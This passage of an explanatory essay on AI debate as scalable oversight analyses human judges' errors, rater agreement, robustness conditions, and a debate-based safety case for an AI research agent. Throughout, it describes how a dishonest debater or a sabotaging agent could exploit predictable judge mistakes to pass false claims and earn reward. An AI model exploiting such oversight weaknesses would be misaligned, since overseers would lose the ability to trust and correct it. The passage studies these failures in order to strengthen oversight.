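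This counts against the idea that a list of small questions makes people better judges. It is weaker evidence against the debate protocols, because the participants still had to give an overall verdict and work out for themselves what each small answer implied. The questions also came from the model whose answer was under review. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought at least one question on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, but often fewer than half were, and an honest Bob would have picked out a useful one.

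### Agreement

Researchers who evaluate AI systems often have several people rate the same output and report how much the raters agree. One common measure is **kappa**, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Agreement on overall judgements varies by study and by field. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts chose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.35 for the arts. *ResearchQA* (2025), which asked experts to compare answers to research questions, reports 84% agreement.

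If small questions produced more agreement, ratings of single criteria should do better than this. The evidence is mixed. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two sets of labels for 50 items from a test collection:

| Criterion | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.87 |
| Satisfaction | 0.78 |
| Helpfulness | 0.78 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.62 |
| Specificity | 0.57 |
| Response length | 0.51 |

The two sets of labels agreed more on satisfaction and helpfulness, which are broad impressions, than on factual accuracy or length. Most disagreements about accuracy concerned omissions, which counted as factual gaps in one set of labels but not in the other. Length was difficult to judge because no one had defined the boundary between "just right" and "too brief". Accuracy and length look like narrow criteria, but they lack the definite answer that a good leaf question needs.

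The table is only suggestive evidence. The first set of labels was assigned when the artificial examples were written, so the figures do not measure agreement between two independent people. There are also two versions of kappa, one of which gives partial credit for near misses.

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, note that human graders tend to be inconsistent, especially as a grading scheme becomes more detailed. They studied 631 written answers by economics and medical students, which two to five people had graded on a total of 103 criteria. For 91 of the criteria, replacing one of the graders with the best-performing combination of AI model and prompt did not lower agreement.

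Overall marks also have a statistical advantage. If a mark combines ten criteria and a grader is slightly too generous on some and too strict on others, the errors partly cancel. A recursive debate loses this advantage because it ends at a single small question, though the verifier can recover some of it by asking several people that question.

Graders using a detailed scheme can be prone to the **halo effect**, in which their general impression of a piece of work influences the mark they give each part. Judges who each see only one part, as in Ought's experiment, should be less prone to it. Ought's judges still disagreed widely about the same step, so the halo effect cannot be the only source of disagreement.

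Experts can also apply a narrow criterion too loosely. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), 25 machine learning experts compared research plans from a model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, but when they checked each plan against a list of requirements, the difference was modest (79.8% met after training, 73.8% before). The experts tended to tick an item even if the plan addressed it imperfectly. A dishonest Alice could exploit this by mentioning a control group that is useless for the comparison.

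The wording of a question may matter as much as its size. "Does the plan include a control group?" and "Is the control group adequate?" are both short, but only the second would catch Alice. *ResearchQA* asked experts to rate how fully each answer covered each item on a five-point scale, and they chose "completely" only 12.3% of the time. The two studies used different material, so the gap between 12.3% and nearly 80% has many possible causes.

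Asking separate questions about the research plans also revealed weaknesses that the overall preference didn't show. Experts preferred the trained model's plans overall 70% of the time and thought they addressed the requirements better in 77.1% of comparisons, but found them more feasible in only 36.4% and clearer to carry out in 43.7%.

### Older research on separate judgements

Long before AI debate, psychologists studied whether people judge more accurately when a question is split into parts. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), people estimated unfamiliar quantities either directly or by estimating several factors and multiplying them. Splitting helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. For other quantities, it often made the estimates less accurate. Multiplication can compound errors. If someone overestimates each of three factors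 by 20%, the result is 73% too high.

In *Assessing the Merits and Faults of Holistic and Disaggregated Judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) compared two ways of rating colleges and job applicants. People either gave each college or applicant a single overall rating or rated their characteristics separately. For the colleges, the combined separate ratings followed the stated characteristics more closely. This result is about consistency, since there was no correct answer about which college was best. People still preferred to give overall ratings.

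In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) recommend combining separate assessments with an overall judgment when making business decisions. A group lists the important aspects of a decision, assesses each independently on the facts, and only then forms an overall view. This is meant to stop an early impression from shaping everything that follows. The group still makes the overall judgment, whereas a debate protocol replaces it with a fixed rule.

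The difference matters when the list is incomplete. Executives who notice they have forgotten something important can still take it into account at the end. A judge who answers one narrow question can't do this, so the aggregator has to be right beforehand.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Researchers often report agreement between raters because they have no answer key for measuring accuracy. Huang and colleagues object that agreement can't reveal blind spots the raters share. A numerical example shows how far agreement can diverge from accuracy.

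Raters can agree more often on a question that most of them get wrong than on one that most get right. Suppose 95% of raters overlook a serious flaw in a caffeine trial. Any two raters will give the same answer about 90% of the time, but only 5% of raters are right. If 70% of raters see the flaw in another trial, two raters will agree only 58% of the time, but the majority of 101 raters would almost certainly be right.

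Disagreement limits how accurate raters can be. If two raters disagree about a yes-or-no question with a definite answer, one of them must be wrong. The experts who compared research reports disagreed 28.6% of the time, so if each comparison had a right answer, they must on average have been wrong at least 14.3% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally common on every pair, each would have been wrong about 17% of the time. These estimates may not apply to questions of taste, which may have no right answer.

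Asking more people helps only if their mistakes differ. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* grouped its judges and combined their votes before and after they read a debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, while votes weighted by confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, as 63.0% of judges were right before they talked the debate over and 62.2% were right afterwards. This favours having raters answer separately, as debate protocols do.

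Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. When the researchers kept only answers in which judges rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the answers remained. A protocol could ask for a second opinion when a judge is unsure, but people can also grow more confident in a wrong answer, as Recchia and colleagues' participants did.

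### An experiment that would compare them

To find out whether people judge small questions more reliably, researchers would have to give the same people the same debates and vary only the question. They could start with 100 correct literature reviews in which an AI system records every step, as Alice does in the caffeine review, and then plant one error in each of 50 of them that changes its conclusion. Alice would defend every review and Bob would attack it, and both would try to win.

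Each participant would judge several debates, never the same one twice, with chance deciding which question they receive for each:

| | Overall verdict | Query that Bob chooses | Query chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the participant reads | The review and the whole debate | One entry, its evidence, Bob's objection and Alice's reply | One entry and its evidence |
| Question | Is the review's conclusion right? | Is this entry right? | Is this entry right? |
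| What it measures | How often people pick the right winner | How often the protocol picks the right winner | How well people answer small questions in general |

The third condition separates the effect of a question's size from the effect of how someone chose it. In a correct review, Bob's best strategy is to find an entry that is right but looks wrong. Suppose people would misjudge only 2 of the caffeine review's 160 leaves. They would answer almost 99% of randomly chosen questions correctly, but a dishonest Bob who can predict their mistakes would always pick one of those two. An experiment in which Bob is always honest would not show this effect.

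The researchers should score the winner as well as the answer. If Bob disputes a sound entry and overlooks the real error, a participant may correctly say that the entry is fine, and the wrong debater wins. To score the answers, the researchers need a key that does not depend on agreement among ordinary raters. They know where they planted errors, and specialists with unlimited time could check the entries that Bob disputes in the correct reviews.

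Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a further measure, which asks how much better an AI system does by telling the truth. If *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the system defends, the measure is

log(*p* when the answer is true) − log(*p* when the answer is false).

Judges can look accurate simply because today's systems usually tell the truth. One measure avoids this problem by comparing what a system earns for telling the truth with what it earns for lying. It takes the difference between the natural logarithms of the two scores, so a system that earns 0.8 for the truth and 0.6 for a lie has a difference of about 0.29. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used this measure only with AI judges. The proposed experiment could compare how often Alice wins when her review is correct with how often she wins when it is incorrect.

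A fair comparison would also report accuracy for an equal amount of human time, not just for a single answer. If an overall verdict takes 15 minutes and a narrow query takes three, five people can answer the query with the same total human time as one verdict.

The experiment could also test the claim about rhetoric if one side used jargon or fallacies in half of the debates. This would take more people than the Brown study had. If each person judged one debate and narrow queries removed the 8.6-point shift completely, researchers would need about 650 people for each of the two kinds of question to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If narrow queries only halved the shift, they would need about 2,600 for each. At the Brown study's rate of up to $5 a person, payments would total about $6,500 for the smaller version and $26,000 for the larger.

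If people judged random questions well but Bob's badly, breaking arguments into smaller pieces would not be enough, and protocols would also need to limit which questions a debater may send. If people judged both badly, the questions would be too hard even though they are small, and the first things to try would be better evidence or more expert raters.

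## What a wrong answer to a small question does to the final verdict

When one human answer settles a debate, a wrong answer can reverse the result. Suppose Alice correctly claims that a contract is safe to sign because all 100 of its clauses are acceptable. If people would wrongly object to clause 37, Bob can dispute that clause, the judge will agree with him, and Alice's true claim will lose. Alice could foresee the mistake and concede clause 37, but the contract counts as safe only if every clause is acceptable, so her own answers would then imply that the contract is unsafe.

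The same kind of mistake can let a false claim win. If clause 37 is the only bad clause and people would approve it, Bob loses even if he honestly disputes it.

### When a debater picks the leaf

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how often this happens, because a debater who picks the leaf can pick one that people misjudge. Suppose people would misjudge each leaf with probability 5%, independently of the others. They would get a randomly chosen leaf wrong 5% of the time, but the probability that an argument with 100 leaves contains at least one they would misjudge is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A dishonest Bob who can find such a leaf will defeat almost every true claim that rests on an argument of this size.

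To hold Bob's chance to 5%, people could misjudge no more than about one leaf in 1,950. With a million leaves, the limit would be about one in 20 million. Training raters will not make them that accurate on questions of judgement.

The 99.4% figure holds if Bob can tell which leaves people would misjudge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that debaters can predict human answers accurately, and a dishonest Bob can use the same ability to find people's mistakes. If he predicts them imperfectly, his chance of winning is between 5% and 99.4%.

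If somebody else has fixed the argument, a lying Alice is in a weaker position than a lying Bob. He needs people to misjudge only one leaf, but she needs them to misjudge every leaf she lies about, because an honest Bob will dispute one that they get right. If she has to lie about three leaves, and people have an independent 5% chance of misjudging each one, her chance of winning is 1 in 8,000. In recursive debate, though, Alice usually writes the decomposition herself, so she can look for an argument with a single false leaf that people will believe.

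### Noise and shared mistakes

Bob can exploit a mistake only if it is predictable. Some errors are noise, such as when a rater is tired, misreads a number, or would answer differently tomorrow. A **systematic error** is one that most people make on the same question for the same reason.

Taking the majority answer from several raters reduces random errors, but it makes a wrong answer more likely when the question misleads most people. If five raters each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. If a misleading question raises each rater's chance of being wrong to 80%, the majority is wrong 94.2% of the time, and a larger panel would be wrong even more often.

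Two sets of questions can behave quite differently in a debate even if raters are equally accurate on both on average. In the table, raters are right 80% of the time in both sets. In the first, every question misleads one rater in five. In the second, a quarter of the questions each mislead four raters in five, and every rater gets the rest right.

| How often the answer is wrong | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on a quarter of leaves |
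|---|---|---|
| One rater, random leaf | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of five, random leaf | 5.8% | 23.6% |
| One rater, leaf that a dishonest Bob picks | 20% | 80% |
| Majority of five, leaf that a dishonest Bob picks | 5.8% | 94.2% |

When the errors are spread evenly, Bob gains nothing by choosing, and a small panel solves most of the problem. Average accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two columns. An experiment would have to put each question to many people and measure how the errors are distributed across questions.

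Experts make shared mistakes too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted. A poll of physicists in 1880 would have confirmed it, and a larger poll would have been more convincing. Physicists abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A debate leaves no time for such a correction because it ends as soon as the judge has answered.

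Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. This is reasonable for training, because a debater learns from thousands of results and an occasional wrong one does little harm. It is less reassuring when a single debate decides whether to accept a particular contract.

Whether a judge's errors are random or systematic also depends on the debaters. A commenter on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* pointed out that people err more when they are ill, rushed or stressed, and that manipulation tends to push their errors in a predictable direction. A debater who learns which wording confuses tired raters can turn some random error into systematic error.

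Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question as another way to add redundancy. This helps if the mistake comes from the wording. For example, raters may overlook a problem when asked whether a caffeine trial has a clear flaw, but notice it when asked whether the students who dropped out could account for the result. But rephrasing won't help raters who don't know that dropouts can bias a trial.

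### A question that raters get wrong with confidence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' Lipschitz condition limits how much the outcome can change when the raters' answers change. The limit is *K* times the largest gap between the two sets of answers on any single question. If one set is the correct answers and the other is what raters actually say, the condition might seem to protect a result against human error.

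If every rater is wrong about one trial, the gap on that question is 1, so the chance that the plan returns "yes" may change by anything less than *K*. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out when *K* is 1 or more.

The actual effect could be tiny, because wrongly including one trial out of 40 often doesn't change a review's conclusion. But the bound depends only on the worst question, so it is the same whether raters are wrong about one trial or all 40. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it to limit the harm from an Alice who misstates every figure slightly, and it suits that purpose. It is less suited to a judge who is usually right but occasionally quite wrong.

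The bound is useful only if few raters are wrong on each question. Suppose a plan would return "yes" with probability 2/3 if people answered correctly, and that probability must stay above one half with their actual answers. Then *K* times the largest gap can be at most 1/6. If *K* is 3, no more than about 5.6% of raters can be wrong on any question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their theorem for noisy judgement only partly addresses human fallibility. They ask whether debate could cope with a judge who is wrong on a limited set of questions, either arbitrary or chosen at random. The arbitrary set is harder to handle because all the mistakes could fall on the questions where they do the most damage.

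Chen and colleagues' *ε*-robustness fits this problem better than a condition on the largest gap, because it counts wrong answers. It covers both Alice's lies and people's mistakes, but the two share one margin. Suppose a computation is 5%-robust. With perfect judges, the verifier has to catch an Alice who lies about more than 5% of the answers, which takes 40 checks under the 2/*ε* rule. If people share mistaken beliefs about 4% of the answers, only 1% is left for Alice's lies, and the verifier needs 200 checks.

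Alice also has to list the answers people will give, including the wrong ones. If she listed the correct answers instead, 4% would differ from people's answers, and she would pass all 200 checks about once in 3,500 attempts.

### Random checks with fallible judges

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob is supposed to pick each part by a weighted random draw. In a tree with 99 parts at each of three levels, a run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and 191 runs catch it 95% of the time if a single loss is enough to reject the claim. Li and colleagues assume the judge answers correctly and give no figures for a judge who errs, so the figures that follow come from simple arithmetic on the 1/64 and an assumed error rate.

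Suppose each human answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. An honest Alice then loses 5% of her runs, so her chance of getting through 191 runs without a loss is about 1 in 18,000. The rule of rejecting a claim after a single loss would therefore reject nearly every true claim.

A lying Alice whose false leaf comes up only once in 64 runs would lose 6.4% of the time. Over 191 runs, she would lose about 12 and the honest Alice about 10. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, so the human errors make the lie hard to detect.

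One remedy is a threshold. The verifier could reject the claim only if Alice loses more than about 5.7% of her runs. To make both kinds of mistake rarer than 5%, it would need around 2,900 runs. Alternatively, it could put each leaf to seven people and take the majority:

| Rule | Human answers | True claims rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per leaf, reject after any loss | 191 | More than 99.9% | Almost none |
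| One rater per leaf, reject if Alice loses over 5.7% of runs | About 2,900 | 5% | 5% |
| Seven raters per leaf, reject after any loss | 1,337 | 3.6% | 5% |

The panel of seven needs less than half as many answers as the threshold. The threshold also requires knowing the human error rate very precisely. If people err on 6.4% of an honest Alice's questions instead of 5%, she looks exactly like the liar.

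Neither remedy works the same way when the errors are systematic. If everybody would misjudge the same 5% of leaves, seven raters will agree on the wrong answer to each of them, and an honest Alice who insists on the truth still loses 5% of her runs. She can do better by conceding those leaves, if her argument doesn't depend on them.

Suppose 66 of 99 papers support her claim, but people would wrongly reject three of them. If she says that 63 support it, she still has a majority, and no judge will contradict her. But her argument is now more fragile. Reversing the majority takes 14 errors instead of 17, so its fractional block sensitivity rises from about 3.9 to 4.5. Under a limit of 4, she would lose at once. Raising the limit to 4.5 would prevent that, but with three levels the guaranteed catch rate would fall from 1 in 64 to about 1 in 91, and the verifier would need 272 runs instead of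 191.

The sensitivity limit also partly protects against people's mistakes in Alice's favour. With 99 papers and a limit of 4, she must claim that at least 66 support her. If fewer than 50 really do, at least 17 of those answers are false. She is safe from every possible draw only if people misjudge all of them.

With three levels of this kind, people would have to misjudge at least 17³, or 4,913, of the 970,299 leaves (about 0.5%) for the final verdict to be wrong. Random mistakes on 5% of the leaves would almost never fall in the right places to cause this. But Alice chooses the splits, and if she could arrange the tree around people's mistakes, mistakes on about 0.5% of the leaves would be enough.

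### Who draws the leaf

Li and colleagues leave the random draw to Bob. If the judge is perfect, this doesn't harm an honest Alice, because she wins at every leaf. But a dishonest Bob can exploit a fallible judge by pretending, in every run, that the draw has landed on a leaf people would misjudge.

A public lottery would remove this power. Alice and Bob could draw the leaf with a pair of secret numbers, as they do in doubly-efficient debate to decide whether a study stays in. If 66 parts have equal weight and the numbers give 0.47, the debate continues with the 32nd part. An honest Alice would then face a misjudged leaf only as often as one is drawn by chance.

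A lottery also loses the benefit of an honest Bob, who can go straight to the one bad clause in a 100-clause contract. A random draw finds that clause 1% of the time, so a 95% chance of finding it takes 299 draws, which is slower than reading the whole contract. Lotteries therefore suit arguments that can tolerate some errors. If an argument fails when any one step fails, the verifier must either trust Bob to choose the question or check nearly every step.

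### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving takes a different approach in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions and that nobody knows which ones. (If researchers do know where people go wrong, he hopes that they can deal with those errors by other means.) His protocol then lets Bob replace some of the judge's answers:

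1. Bob sees the main question and chooses a rule that marks certain questions as ones to reject.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction *ε* of all questions.
3. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can put any answer he likes in place of the human one.

When Alice relies on people's mistakes, an honest Bob marks those questions and supplies the correct answers. A dishonest Bob can also overturn correct answers this way, so Alice needs an argument that holds whichever questions he marks. Irving states that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an *ε*-fraction of errors. He tentatively expects something similar for debaters with limited computing power.

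The contract with 100 necessary clauses would fail this test if Bob could mark even one of them. A true claim may also need twice the margin you would expect from *ε*, because a dishonest Bob can leave people's own mistakes alone and mark other questions, making up to 2*ε* of the answers wrong.

Bob's rule has to cover every question that might come up, so he can't write it out. Irving adapts cross-examination to solve this. Before the debate begins, the verifier takes a snapshot of Bob, which Irving calls Cliff. Whenever a question reaches the judge, a fresh copy of Cliff says whether to reject it. Cliff keeps no memory between questions, so he can't adjust his answers to suit the debate. The verifier also tests Cliff on a sample of questions to confirm that he doesn't reject too many, and this takes no human time. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which human answers to distrust,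 and Irving thinks this could be very hard.

A harder problem is defining "a fraction of questions". Suppose *ε* is 2%, and the verifier measures it against 10,000 questions of the kind that raters normally answer. Bob can mark 200 questions. The caffeine review has only 160 leaves, so he could mark them all and overturn any true answer. If the verifier measures the 2% against the leaves of this review alone, Bob can mark only three.

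Irving distinguishes between a natural distribution of questions, such as the ones people usually receive, and the distribution that trained debaters produce. Trained debaters might send judges strange questions that make up a tiny part of the natural distribution, and people could get most of those wrong while answering nearly all the others correctly. Researchers can always observe which questions the debaters send, but they still have to assume that people answer them well enough.

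Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, made the objection with an idealized case in which an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop replaces the judge. If the main question is about one program, Bob can reject every oracle answer that bears on it, because those are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. Alice can then win only if she can prove her answer without the oracle.

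Dai also asked how anyone could set *ε* by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answers. Irving replied that researchers can sometimes get more accurate answers by giving larger and more expert teams more time, then compare them with the usual answers. Otherwise, they could raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing", because it bases *ε* on what keeps the system useful rather than on what is safe. The comparison with expert teams is also limited because it can't reveal mistakes that the experts share.

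### "Good human input" in a safety case

A **safety case** is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe where its developers plan to use it. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate to give correct answers, and keep training it while it works.

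One key assumption, "good human input", is that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough across the questions that reach the judge. A model that simulates people would give most of these answers, so both people's systematic errors and the simulator's errors in predicting people must be limited.

Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to gather evidence about how reliable the human judges are. In mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' answers with known ones, though accuracy there may not carry over to research decisions. In other fields, they can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. No one knows how low the error rate must be. Buhl and colleagues expect this assumption about the judges to be among the most challenging parts of the case. They propose better tools for judges, careful choices about how many judges to use and what kind, and protocols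 that let debaters block claims people are likely to misjudge. The last proposal is close to Irving's idea.

The sketch allows for some wrong answers because it covers a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad actions can do only limited damage. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and each has a 1% chance of being bad, 10 will be bad on average. If effective sabotage takes 50 bad actions, independent errors would practically never reach that number.

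Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each remaining error has the worst possible effect, but their calculation still depends on the 1%. If the agent has learned which situations mislead the judges, it could seek them out, and a single run might contain far more than 10 bad actions. Continued training can't correct an agent that earns its reward by exploiting a mistake the judges keep making, because it corrects agents only when they drift away from what the judges reward.

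As an extra check on the final paper, a version of the model debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if every debate finds in its favour. If each of ten debates has an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, all ten will pass it once in ten billion attempts. But if people misjudge one crucial question and every debate ends at that question, the false paper will pass all ten. The rule also rejects many sound papers. If each debate has an independent 5% chance of rejecting a sound paper, only about 60% of sound papers will pass all ten.

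*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which came out a year after the sketch and shares three authors with it, argues that current protocols assume a single person can give a clear and correct answer to each subtask. But experts will continue to disagree about some subtasks in alignment research, such as judging how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a different model is plotting against its developers. The paper still describes decomposition as useful if each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole task, but how often this is true in alignment research is an open question.

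They also propose two ways to measure it. Researchers could use tasks that are easy for an expert to check but not for a non-expert, and treat the expert's answer as the correct one. They could also use finished research projects whose results are too recent for the AI model to know. Either method would provide some of the right answers that Dai found missing, though for easier questions than the ones that matter most.

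### Judgements that stay broad

Even if every leaf question were answered perfectly, people would still have to decide some large questions, such as whether the leaves together settle the claim. Li and colleagues let the aggregator refuse any split whose validity is hard to verify, and require that people can easily verify the splits it accepts. In their example of the published papers, they suppose that "we" would believe a claim if most of the correct papers supported it. Whether a majority of papers is a good enough reason is a judgement about the whole argument, and none of the leaf questions covers that judgement.

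A mistake in judging a split is worse than one at a leaf. If people accept an invalid split, Bob may have no false subclaim to dispute. In that case, Alice wins no matter how many times the verifier repeats the debate.

An invalid split can also look valid because a word changes meaning between the parts. Buhl and colleagues note that judges who see only the leaves may not notice. Cross-examination deals with this, but prover-estimator debate, the basis of their sketch, does not. They hope a later protocol will combine the two.

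Choosing the aggregator is also a broad judgement, especially when the parts depend on one another. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if the papers all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false in a way that undermines them all, the chance is at least 10%. An aggregator that assumes independent errors would therefore produce far too much confidence, even if judges assessed each paper correctly.

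These connections can be hard to see, and groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. An AI agent could select a few key papers so that there is less to combine, but people would then have to trust its selection. Another proposal in the same paper is to have an agent write a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent tries to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success determines the new studies' score. People would have fewer results to check and combine, but would still have to judge how those results are related.

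Finally, someone has to decide whether the plan answers the question. The researcher who asked about caffeine may want to know whether students remember the material a year later, while the plan measures only final exam results. Raters could correctly approve every step of that plan, because each step is good practice on its own.

When people write the plan, they can examine it closely because they use it many times. If they spend 100 hours on it and then use it for 10,000 reviews, that is 36 seconds per review, but any mistake affects all 10,000. When Alice writes a new plan for each question, people can't spread their time across reviews in this way. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, they judge whether each step of her justification is clearly correct. Those judgments show whether the plan answers the researcher's question only if one of the steps gives the reason it does, and people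 would have to understand the question as well as the researcher does to judge that step.
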